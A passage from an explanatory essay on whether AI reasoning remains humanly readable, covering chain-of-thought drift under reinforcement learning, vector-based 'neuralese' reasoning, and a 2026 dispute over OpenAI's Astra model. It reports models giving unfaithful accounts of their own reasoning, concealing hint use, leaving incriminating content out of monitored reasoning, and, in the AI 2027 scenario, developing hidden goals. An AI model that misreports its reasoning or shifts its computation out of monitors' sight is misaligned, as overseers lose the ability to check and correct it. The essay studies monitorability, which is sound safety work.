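A well-trained model has to get these relative probabilities right. Under the assumption, the context affects them only through what it reveals about the hidden variables, so f(x) must contain that information. Given enough different tokens, one can solve the equations for f(x), and the result is

f(x) ≈ A · [ log p(z₁ | x), …, log p(z_ℓ | x) ] + b

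In words, the final vector is a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of the hidden variables' possible values, plus a constant.

This requires three conditions. First, the vectors for the tokens must be varied enough, which is easy to satisfy. Second, the context must leave almost no doubt about the hidden variables, which is harder because much real text is ambiguous until later. Third, the probabilities of the hidden variables must depend very little on which token comes next. Liu and colleagues defend the third condition by arguing that a token usually involves only a few concepts, but it is hard to reconcile with pairs such as "is" and "was", which differ in tense.

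A larger problem is that Liu and colleagues define a concept as a hidden variable whose values each correspond to a "human-interpretable semantic attribute", but their proof never uses this property. If nobody could name some of the variables behind the text, the same proof would still put them into the mixture alongside tense and topic. The derivation therefore gives a reason to expect that activations encode, approximately linearly, whatever shapes human text. It cannot show that people will be able to interpret all of it, because Liu and colleagues assume this in their definition.

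The experiments have a similar limit. Liu and colleagues built an autoencoder based on the formula and tested it on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They used 27 concepts for which researchers had already made pairs of texts that differ in one respect. The correlation between its features and separate estimates of the concepts was about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for ordinary sparse autoencoders. The new autoencoder was better at finding concepts that people had specified in advance, but the test can't detect any others.

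### Familiar content in an unfamiliar code

Showing that activations track familiar things does not show that people can read them. Samuel Pepys's diary was largely about meals, money and office politics, but he kept it in shorthand, and the student who transcribed it around 1820 needed about three years. The student did not know that the manual for the shorthand was in Pepys's own library, and no such manual exists for activations.

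Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 differently from how it says it does. Anthropic's researchers found that it uses two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum, while the other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the 1. Sums and last digits are familiar concepts, but no one could have guessed the actual method from the model's explanation, and researchers needed special tools to find it in the model's internal computations.

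The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum. One example was a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. The year of publication had to end in 5, because 1959 + 36 is 1995. A person who saw only that example might have labelled the feature a citation feature.

The geometry of a model's representations can also be unfamiliar. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Engels and others, which found that models arranged days of the week and months of the year in circles and used those circles to calculate with them. A circle is a sensible way to store days because Monday follows Sunday, but no language writes them that way.

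In the machine-code scenario, machines invent their own replacement for human language, and people can't translate it. The evidence on activations supports the first claim for their format, but much of the content that researchers have identified in them comes from human writing. This gives researchers something to look for when they translate activations, though the work is slow. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that understanding the paths behind a prompt of only tens of words took a person a few hours, and that its method captured only a fraction of the computation. Newer tools, such as the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders, try to translate activations into words more directly.

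## Written reasoning under reinforcement learning

A chain of thought consists of ordinary tokens, so people can read it without the tools needed to interpret activations. Reinforcement learning can make it harder to read, because a reward for correct answers does not depend on how the reasoning is worded. Since 2025, researchers have found models whose reasoning switches between languages or repeats odd words. They disagree about whether this is the normal result of such training or a fault in particular models.

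### Why the reward ignores wording

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this kind of training in unusual detail. The model writes 16 responses to each question, and a program checks the final answers. Training then compares each response's reward r_i with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

If A_i is positive, training makes every token in that response more probable. If it is negative, training makes every token less probable.

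Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A_i is about 1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one. One correct response might be in plain English, another might switch to Chinese halfway through, and a third might include a line of nonsense. A_i is about 1.73 for all three, so training makes the nonsense more likely along with the steps that led to the answer.

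Over many questions, useless text should turn up in wrong responses about as often as in correct ones, so training should reward and penalise it about equally. But each update uses a limited number of responses, so the balance is never exact. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) lists "spurious drift" from this sort of noise among the ways reinforcement learning could make reasoning harder to monitor. Training will consistently favour odd text that helps even slightly.

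Pretraining is the main reason models don't abandon human language during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model writes, and a model trained on trillions of tokens of human text almost never writes a sentence in an invented code. The code therefore has few chances to earn a reward. Small departures, such as a foreign word or an unusual use of an English one, are common enough to be reinforced.

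A KL penalty somewhat discourages a model from drifting away from an earlier version, but DeepSeek made it very weak. With β at 0.001, the penalty for the unusual token in the first section's example would fall from 0.69 to about 0.007. The company also replaced the earlier model in the formula with the current one every 400 steps. After each replacement, the penalty no longer counted any previous drift, so it slowed the model's drift but didn't keep the model close to its starting point.

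### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek used these settings to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the closest thing to a public test of what happens when developers don't direct how a model reasons. The company skipped the usual training on worked solutions because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning was placed between two markers. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

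The reasoning also became hard to read, and some responses combined English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the underlying model having learned from several languages, mainly these two. The mixing is inconvenient for a reader who knows only one of them, but both are human languages.

The same training strengthened the human habit of checking one's work and made the plain English words people use for it more common. The number of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in the responses increased five- to sevenfold, though part of this must be due to the responses getting longer. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and surged after step 8,000. In one response, the model stops partway through an equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and starts the problem again.

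For DeepSeek-R1, the version intended for general use, the company first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It also added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

If English is the target language and 150 of 200 words are in English, this reward is 0.75. DeepSeek added it to the reward for the answer. Later, the company filtered out responses with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks and used the rest as training examples.

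DeepSeek measured the effect of the language reward by training a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, with and without it. The proportion of words in the target language stayed stable with the reward but fell steadily during training without it. The model trained with the reward did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. This is a small loss for more readable reasoning, although a test on one small model can't show how big the loss would be for a large model trained for much longer. The formula also checks only which language the words belong to, so a random list of English words would get the full reward when the target language is English.

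### How often reasoning becomes illegible

Arun Jose tried to measure the wider problem in a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. In the main experiment on DeepSeek-R1, the model answered 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, three times each. Jose removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder. GPT-4o then graded the reasoning, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read. A discussion under the forum post *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes average scores of 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1, 3.78 for QwQ and about 3.3 for smaller models trained on R1's output.

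The result for R1 did not hold up. R1's parameters are public, so many companies run copies of it for their customers, and Jose had sent requests to one called Targon. The blogger nostalgebraist, who devised the logit lens, reran Jose's code through another company, Novita, and reported the results in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026).

| | R1 on Targon | R1 on Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
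| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. Of the 60 least readable Targon responses, 42 reached a wrong answer. On the questions where Targon's reasoning was worst, 78 per cent of its answers were wrong, compared with 48 per cent of Novita's. The most likely explanation is a fault in Targon's copy. Both companies apparently stored the parameters at the same reduced precision, so the precision can't be the cause. DeepSeek no longer offered an official version for comparison.

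Jose replied that the re-run was convincing and that the paper had made some claims without good evidence. The grader had also marked down some reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. Jose was less sure that the results for the Qwen family, which includes QwQ, depended on the company running the model.

It is still unclear whether illegible passages help a model reach its answer. Jose had collected 100 responses to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between readability and correctness, although the more readable responses were correct more often on some questions and less often on others. Jose pointed out that an illegible passage could be worse than a clear one but still better than no reasoning. The comparison between Targon and Novita is evidence only that clear reasoning works better than illegible reasoning. To find out whether the garbled text helps,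 one would have to stop the model where the garbling starts and ask for an answer, which nostalgebraist did not try.

Legibility scores also depend on the grader. According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers have defined legibility by whether people can follow the text, by a strong AI judge's estimate of whether they can, or by whether a weak checker can use the text to catch bad responses. A strong judge may fill in a missing step without detecting the gap, so it can give a good grade to reasoning that a weaker reader couldn't follow.

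### Odd words in o3 and its successors

OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, produced some of the strangest published reasoning, with phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Researchers found "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often in its reasoning as in ordinary web text. It also used "vantage", "marinade" and "parted" unusually often. Participants in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* noted similar words in published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

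Writing "disclaim" twice doesn't shorten the reasoning, so this doesn't look like shorthand, even though developers often penalize long reasoning. *Some evidence against the idea strange CoT stems from incentives* describes a small experiment that also counts against compression as the cause.

One of the researchers who had counted o3's odd words offered a different account in the discussion. Versions of o3 from before its safety training already used some words in unusual ways but did not produce long runs of repeated words. Most of the repetition appeared after the safety training, which included direct training on the text of the reasoning. On this account, rewards for correct answers caused the drift in usage, but the most bizarre passages came from the later safety training.

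The safety organization Apollo Research measured how often GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's 2026 coding model, used non-Latin scripts in its reasoning. According to the model's system card, 0.55 per cent of reasoning tokens were in such scripts, more than thirty times the 0.016 per cent for GPT-5. The foreign words usually made sense as replacements for English ones, and were more frequent when the model was stuck in a repetitive loop. As with R1-Zero, the sentences remained mostly English, with the rest in other human languages.

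### Karpathy's remark

In September 2024, days after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, Andrej Karpathy wrote on X that developers would know they were doing reinforcement learning properly when their models stopped using English in the chain of thought. The remark suggests that English is left over from pretraining, and that thorough enough reinforcement learning would replace it with something more effective.

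R1-Zero partly fits the remark, because its reasoning became less like ordinary English as its answers improved. However, DeepSeek made R1's reasoning more readable, and R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same competition, slightly above R1-Zero's 77.9. R1 also had other kinds of extra training, so the scores don't isolate the effect of readability, but reasoning in English can't have lowered R1's score much. In the re-run of Jose's experiment, the readable copy of R1 was also the more accurate.

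Later models don't show the trend Karpathy expected either. In the forum discussion, nostalgebraist argued that o3 is an outlier. The reasoning of Gemini, Grok, Qwen, GLM, Kimi and several other families is much closer to ordinary English, and some of these models are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning.

The researcher who had worked on o3's vocabulary objected that outsiders rarely know what developers did to keep the reasoning readable. Anthropic, for example, reportedly applied rewards to the reasoning text of its Claude models until Claude 4.5, and later models still learned from the reasoning of earlier ones. If so, Claude's clear English did not come from answer-only training alone. The same objection applies to R1, which learned from readable examples. But as nostalgebraist replied, a theory that attributes every readable model to hidden countermeasures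 is very hard to test.

Most of the best models so far reason in recognizable English, so Karpathy's remark is wrong as a description of them. It may still be right about what would happen without intervention. A fair test would be to train a large model for much longer than R1-Zero, rewarding only its answers, and publish samples of its reasoning throughout training.

### Why readable reasoning is useful and fragile

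In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and other organizations make the safety case for keeping reasoning readable. They recommend that developers have an automated monitor read the chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. Models that exploit a flaw in a test or follow a malicious instruction on a website often write in their reasoning that they are doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack", so a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch more than one that sees only the model's actions.

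They give two reasons to expect the text to contain useful information. On hard tasks, a transformer has to write some of its reasoning down, because long calculations must pass through text. On easier tasks, models tend to write out their reasoning even though they don't have to. The first reason is stronger, since a model can't simply drop a habit it needs to succeed.

Neither reason guarantees that people can understand the text, because a model could in principle give its words entirely different meanings. For that, Korbak and colleagues rely on what they call a "natural language prior", the tendency of models after pretraining to use words in their reasoning much as people do.

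They consider this arrangement fragile for several reasons. More reinforcement learning could weaken the influence of human text. Training that rewards or punishes the reasoning itself could make it a less reliable record. Training a model only to make its final answers look good can also change its reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. New architectures could let models do long calculations without writing anything. Fortune (2026) says OpenAI reportedly uses one such design, recurrent depth, in its Astra model.

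Reducing one of the first two dangers can increase the other. If reasoning starts to drift, the obvious remedy is to reward readable text, but that is a form of training on the reasoning. DeepSeek's language reward is fairly harmless because it favours no particular content. A reward for reasoning that looks sensible would be riskier, since a model could earn it by writing a plausible argument that has little to do with how it reaches its answer.

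OpenAI's stated policy is to leave its models' written reasoning alone. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that the company hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users so that nobody would feel pressure to make it presentable. If the account of o3's safety training is correct, the policy has had exceptions.

### What the newest models write down

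In December 2025, OpenAI reported that monitorability had not materially declined during two of its largest reinforcement learning runs, and had improved in the early steps. The company defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict particular facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated or used a hint. Text that had turned into an unknown code would have scored badly on this measure, although monitorability is not the same as readability.

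Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The company found no evidence of messages hidden in innocent-looking text.

Pachocki attributes the wider decline to several factors. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at controlling their own reasoning, and improved pretraining has made them much more capable without written reasoning. None of these changes makes the text itself harder to read.

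The last factor affects the argument of Korbak and colleagues especially directly, because it reduces the number of tasks for which a model has to write anything down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. To measure the last factor, AISI had models solve mathematics problems without written working. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A monitor might therefore find clear English in Astra's reasoning and still miss a long calculation that earlier models would have had to write out.

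### Readable text and faithful accounts

A chain of thought is readable if people can follow it. It is faithful if it describes, at least in outline, the computation that produced the answer. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was readable but not faithful. Unclear text can still help a system do its task, as the garbled English messages did in the translation experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela.

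Researchers test faithfulness by changing the prompt or the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on keeping checkable records of AI agents' decisions, summarizes three well-known results. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models' explanations can misreport what influenced an answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted errors and found that the answer often stayed the same. Chen and colleagues later gave reasoning models hints to the correct answer and found that models that used a hint usually did not mention it.

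*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies a similar test to the individual reasoning steps of 16 models, measuring how often the answer depends on a given step. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, the figure was below 18 per cent. For two smaller models trained on R1's output, it was 36 to 40 per cent when they judged whether a film review was positive and 91 to 93 per cent when they solved school mathematics problems.

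The gap between the two tasks makes sense because a model can usually recognize an angry review within its layers, without needing the explanation it writes, while a problem with several steps of arithmetic is more likely to require written working. A model that barely needs its written reasoning on an easy task may therefore still use it on a hard one. The unneeded explanation may also be correct, just as a person can correctly describe afterward why a review sounded angry.

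Training can affect readability and faithfulness together. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) compares several ways of training the same model. Training for faithfulness alone raised an AI judge's readability score by an average of 1.5 points, while training for correctness alone lowered it by 2.1. These changes are small, since the readable models scored around 94, but their direction is what one would expect if requiring a model to use its written steps also encourages clearer writing. The judge saw only the text, so it could grade how easy the reasoning was to follow, but the researchers needed separate tests to find out whether the model had used that reasoning.

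## Reasoning and messages in vectors instead of words

A standard transformer has to write out any calculation that needs more steps than its layers can perform. Researchers have built models that feed a vector back through their layers instead of a token, so they can take extra steps without producing text. They have also built systems in which one model passes its internal vectors to another. Both kinds of vectors are now called neuralese, a term Andreas and colleagues coined for the messages between their simulated cars. Engineers design the channel in each case, but training determines what the vectors represent.

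### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, describe a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". It leaves out the token between one step and the next:

ordinary model: final vector → token → learned vector for that token → next step

Coconut: final vector → next step

A marker after the question switches the model into this mode. After a fixed number of steps (six for mathematics problems), a second marker switches it back, and the model writes its answer in words.

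The model learns to do this in stages, starting with written solutions. For mathematics, Hao and colleagues then replace the first written step of each solution with two vectors, then the first two steps with four vectors, and so on until no written steps remain. The loss covers only the remaining words, so the vectors have to help the model predict those words but don't have to encode the steps they replaced.

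The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. One test, GSM8k, consists of school mathematics problems. In another, ProsQA, the model has to find a path through a web of made-up facts, such as "Alex is a grimpus" and "every grimpus is a rorpus". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
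| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's stages, with a repeated "pause" token instead of vectors | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Coconut's stages, with nothing in place of the deleted steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |

On math problems, the vectors gave about two thirds of the benefit of written reasoning and took about 8 steps instead of 25. On ProsQA, Coconut did far better than written reasoning, in which the model often followed a wrong branch and then made up a fact to get back on track. To see what the vectors were doing, Hao and colleagues interrupted the model and made it continue in words. In one problem, after a single vector, the most likely of Alex's four immediate categories was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After two vectors, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to "rorpus", which it could reach only through "grimpus". It had kept several branches open after the first vector, whereas in writing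 it would have had to choose one.

The last two rows of the table make this result less impressive. On ProsQA, the model with pauses and the model with nothing in place of the deleted steps both did almost as well as the model with vectors. A pause token is the same every time, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer. Most of the improvement on ProsQA must therefore have come from the training in stages. The vectors made a clear difference only in mathematics, where they added 10 points over pauses.

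Coconut is also slow to train. With written text, a transformer can learn from every position at once because all the words are known in advance. Coconut has to compute each vector before it can start on the next, so six vectors require seven passes through the network. Training also depends on solutions written in human language, which are deleted in stages so that the model learns to reason without them. When Hao and colleagues skipped these stages and trained the model to use vectors from the start, it scored 14.4 per cent in mathematics, slightly worse than a model that answered immediately.

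*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) reports a system called Switch that keeps Coconut's vectors and still learns from rewards, so the pressures that act on written reasoning can also act on a model that reasons partly in vectors. Reinforcement learning had seemed to be another obstacle because it makes the tokens in successful responses more probable, but a model computes its vectors instead of drawing them at random, so they have no probability to raise.

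### Looped transformers

Coconut takes its extra steps one after another along the sequence, as if each vector were a word. A looped or recurrent-depth transformer takes them before producing each token, by running some of its layers repeatedly. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. Its first two layers turn the text into vectors e. A block of four layers then runs r times, and two final layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token:

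e = first layers(text)

s_i = block(e, s_{i−1}), for i = 1 to r

probabilities = final layers(s_r)

The starting state s_0 is random. The block receives e again on every loop, which keeps the calculation tied to the text. With 32 loops, the eight layers are equivalent in depth to 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The number of loops was random during training and averaged about 32, so a user can choose how many to run. The model can also stop when another loop would barely change its prediction. In one test, it ran 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics.

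Huginn solved no GSM8k problems with one loop and 35 to 42 per cent with 32, depending on how strictly the researchers scored its answers. Part of that gap arose because the model had rarely trained with so few loops. A twin trained on the same text without looping provides a fairer comparison. Early in training, the twin solved about 2 per cent of the problems and the looped model about 10 per cent, though the looped model also did far more calculation for each token.

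Huginn wrote out its steps on these problems. A looped model still produces ordinary tokens, and looping only lets it do more computation before each one. Its chain of thought can get shorter or leave out more steps, but it doesn't disappear.

Looping mainly saves parameters. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*, writes that in some studies looped transformers matched standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Huginn is a less favourable example. On most tests it performed about as well as OLMo-7B, an ordinary model with twice as many parameters, but its training used about as much computation per token as a 32-billion-parameter model would need. Huginn's total training computation was nearly 50 per cent more than OLMo-7B's, even though OLMo-7B trained on more text.

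Each loop also makes the user wait longer. Transformers keep the keys and values from earlier positions in memory to avoid recomputing them, and *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that standard software stores a separate set for every loop. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn could overwrite old sets and keep only four without lowering its score on a conversation test.

The model was also hard to train. In the first attempt at full scale, it produced the same vector for every token. In the second, it learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so 32 loops were no better than one.

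### Passing one model's memory to another

The stored keys and values, or cache, are a model's working record of the text it has read. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) used caches as messages between models. They first checked that a cache can hold information beyond the words at its own positions. They gave a model some worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the examples' part of the cache. Accuracy was 62.3 per cent, compared with 58.4 per cent when the model had never seen the examples, because reading them had changed the vectors for the question.

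In the main experiments, two models read the same question. The second model can't use the first's cache directly because the two models learned different vectors, so Fu and colleagues trained a third network, the fuser, to convert the first model's cache and add the result to the second's. A switch at each layer determines whether anything is added there. They trained the fuser on next-token prediction with 500,000 examples, keeping the two models fixed. The second model then answered the question from the combined cache.

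The table shows average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests for two small models from the Qwen family.

| What the answering model used | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The question only | 37.0 |
| The question, after further training of the model | 41.5 |
| A written analysis by the other model | 42.6 |
| A cache from a copy of itself | 46.4 |
| A cache from the other model | 48.0 |

The cache beat the written analysis and was much faster. On one test, the first model needed 1.3 seconds to write an analysis of about 80 tokens, while the fuser took 0.09 seconds. But most of the gain also appeared when the answering model received a cache from a copy of itself, which contains no additional knowledge. Only 1.6 of the 11 points depended on using a different model. The comparison also favours the cache, because the fuser was trained extensively and the exchange of written analyses wasn't trained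 at all.

The fuser for this pair has 478 million parameters, nearly as many as either model, and each new pair of models needs its own fuser. When the first model misinterprets a question, its cache can cause the second to answer incorrectly, as a written message could.

Engineers trained a translator between these models, whereas Colossus and Guardian worked out a common language themselves. The translator only converts one set of vectors into another, so someone reading the log would see the question and the answer but not what the models sent each other. Fu and colleagues mention that this could benefit privacy, since no text is exposed.

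### 17 bits and 65,536 bits

The usual argument for neuralese is that vectors have more room than words. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits

or about 17. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, occupies

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

which is nearly 4,000 times as much. This is a comparison between the most a token can convey and the space a vector takes up. A scan of a note that says "yes" may take up a million bits, but it still answers only one yes-or-no question.

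Both figures overstate how much information a model uses. A token that the model was likely to write anyway conveys little. For example, if "key" had a probability of 0.7, choosing it conveys about half a bit. Many of the digits stored in a vector make no difference to later layers. If those layers could distinguish only four levels of each number (an invented figure), the vector would convey at most 8,192 bits. It would convey much less if many of the numbers rose and fell together.

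In one sense, Coconut's vectors also contain no new information, because the model computes them from the question, and anyone with the question and the parameters could compute them again. The vectors store the results of earlier computation, and their usefulness depends on how much of those results the next step can use.

In experiments on Switch, replacing the vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by 66.7 points on problems the system had solved with their help. Replacing them with random vectors of the same length lowered it by only 9.5. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* takes the 9.5 points as evidence that the specific vectors matter. They do matter, but about nine in ten answers stayed correct when the vectors were random. Most of the damage from the zeros probably came from giving the network an input unlike any it had seen in training. The result shows that a vector's size is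 a poor guide to how much information it carries, but not that vectors never carry much.

Also, the 17-bit limit applies only to the route from the last layer back to the first. An ordinary transformer already passes large vectors from one position to the next through attention.

### What probes find in the vectors

Some vector reasoning is readable. When Hao and colleagues ran Coconut's first vector in a mathematics problem through the matrix that normally produces tokens, the result was often an intermediate number from the calculation. The vectors had replaced written steps containing such numbers, which may explain why some could still be recovered.

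Huginn had no written steps to imitate inside its loops. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested it on arithmetic, reading its vectors with the logit lens and with a variant that first passes them through the model's final layers. If Huginn worked through a sum as people do, the intermediate result should become likely in the early loops and the final answer later. The researchers found only limited evidence of this pattern. The decoded results also changed sharply depending on the layer and the lens. Extra loops improved the answers only slightly, and the model did much worse than models that write their steps down.

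A lens can miss information that the model stores in some other form. A probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from the activations, can detect information that the model doesn't use. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) cites work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes recovered properties that a model did not need for its task. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change the vectors and see whether the answer changes, as in the experiment with zeros and random vectors.

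Geiping and colleagues tracked how Huginn's vectors changed from loop to loop. Most settled on a fixed value. Others moved in orbits, including the one for "3" in a problem that begins "Claire makes a 3 egg omelette". The vector for "wrong" in another prompt drifted steadily in one direction, which the model might use to count its loops. The same patterns appeared from different random starting states, so they are not noise. But like the gauges in Golem's conference room, they show activity and not content, and nobody has shown what information an orbit carries about the problem.

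In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) gave models hints and tested how well a monitor could tell whether a model had relied on one. Some models reasoned in words and others in vectors, which the monitors read with probes or by turning them back into text. How well the monitors did depended more on the type of task and their access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was in words. This is encouraging, though checking whether a model used a known hint is much easier than finding out what it is working on without knowing what to look for.

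### Neuralese in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, which brought neuralese to a much wider audience. In the story, in March 2027, a company called OpenBrain uses thousands of copies of its own AI to help replace the written chain of thought with vectors that pass from the model's last layers back to the first. *AI 2027* compares earlier models to a person with short-term memory loss who must keep writing notes. It estimates that the vectors could carry more than 1,000 times as much information as the written text.

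OpenBrain's researchers can no longer read their model's thoughts directly, so they have to either ask the model to summarize them or examine the vectors themselves with inadequate tools. The model later turns out to have goals of its own. In the better of the two endings, the company goes back to models that reason in English.

The machines in the story stop using human language, as they do in *Colossus* and *Her*, but here a company takes it away from them to improve performance. The forecast also explains why no leading company was known to have done this by 2025. Training with vectors is inefficient because the model can't learn from a whole text at once, a problem Hao and colleagues had with Coconut. The forecast assumes that engineers will solve this problem and that the extra capacity will then bring a large gain. Published experiments don't yet show such a gain. Coconut, which the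 forecast cites, was less accurate in mathematics than the same small model reasoning in words.

### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's forthcoming model but would make it reveal less of its "thinking". *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) cites an anonymous source who identified the technique as recurrent depth. Kokotajlo first reacted by swearing, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

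Within hours, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means the number of operations a model must perform in sequence before producing a token. GPT-4, from 2023, could not solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning. Hashim explains that if Astra is at most twice as deep, it should still have to write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses loops.

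The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* supports part of this defence. Running 32 layers twice gives the same depth as running 64 layers once, and there is no obvious reason for the first to be harder to monitor. A looped model also carries nothing extra from one token to the next, unlike the models in *AI 2027*, whose vectors can build up over a whole task. The post gives three or four loops as a guess for Astra. Published models have not been moving towards more loops. Huginn averaged 32, the later Ouro uses four, and Loopie, the largest at 20 billion parameters, uses two.

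Greenblatt objected that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with a "dial" for depth that OpenAI had set low for the time being. An ordinary model has no such dial, because adding layers means training it again. Huginn has one, and could run 64 loops after training with an average of about 32. *What is neuralese?* objected that outsiders had only OpenAI's word for the depth.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Irving raised a more basic problem, which is that limiting depth may not restrict a system much unless the limit is very low. That was the shared view so far of the experts he had asked on circuit complexity, the study of what networks of simple operations can compute. Irving wrote that with a depth in the hundreds, "this is a fake bound". If he is right, Pachocki's figure shows that Astra is not a drastic change from earlier models, but it doesn't show that Astra's unwritten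 reasoning is simple.

Several experts who spoke to Kahn worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications. Such a standard would be more useful than a ban on loops, because it could limit how much a model computes between words, whatever its design.

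### Problems solved with nothing written

AISI's test of mathematics without written working is a more direct measure than depth of what a model can do without writing. Astra could solve problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for models tested earlier. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical report on these tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening faster than AISI expected.

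At first sight, a nearly sevenfold increase is hard to square with a model that is at most twice as deep as GPT-4. But *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments on open models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the time limit. At that rate, doubling the depth would multiply the limit by

2^(log 2 / log 1.3) ≈ 6

so "within a factor of two" may allow a large change. The calculation is rough. The researchers were not confident of the 1.3, repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones, and the models that AISI tested earlier may have been deeper than GPT-4. OpenAI's system card also warns that when AISI tested Astra before its release, the result may have been too high because the model had seen some of the problems in training.

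Better pretraining could explain much of the increase without any change in depth. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. This is plausible, since a model that has learned more facts and shortcuts needs fewer steps to solve the same problem. A company could therefore ban both loops and Coconut's vectors and still see its models write down less of their reasoning with each generation.

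The simplest way to separate the two causes would be to compare Astra with a version trained the same way but without loops, which only OpenAI could do. Outsiders have few substitutes because, according to *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), most open looped models have only been pretrained, and few reason well enough for researchers to study what they write down and what they leave out.

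## Agents that give English words their own meanings

Agents that exchange vectors leave no text for people to read, but most AI agents still write to each other in words. Since 2025, news reports have said that some of these agents had abandoned human language too. In one widely shared case, the agents had changed only the sound of their messages. In others, they kept writing English but used some words in ways an outsider would have to learn.

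### GibberLink

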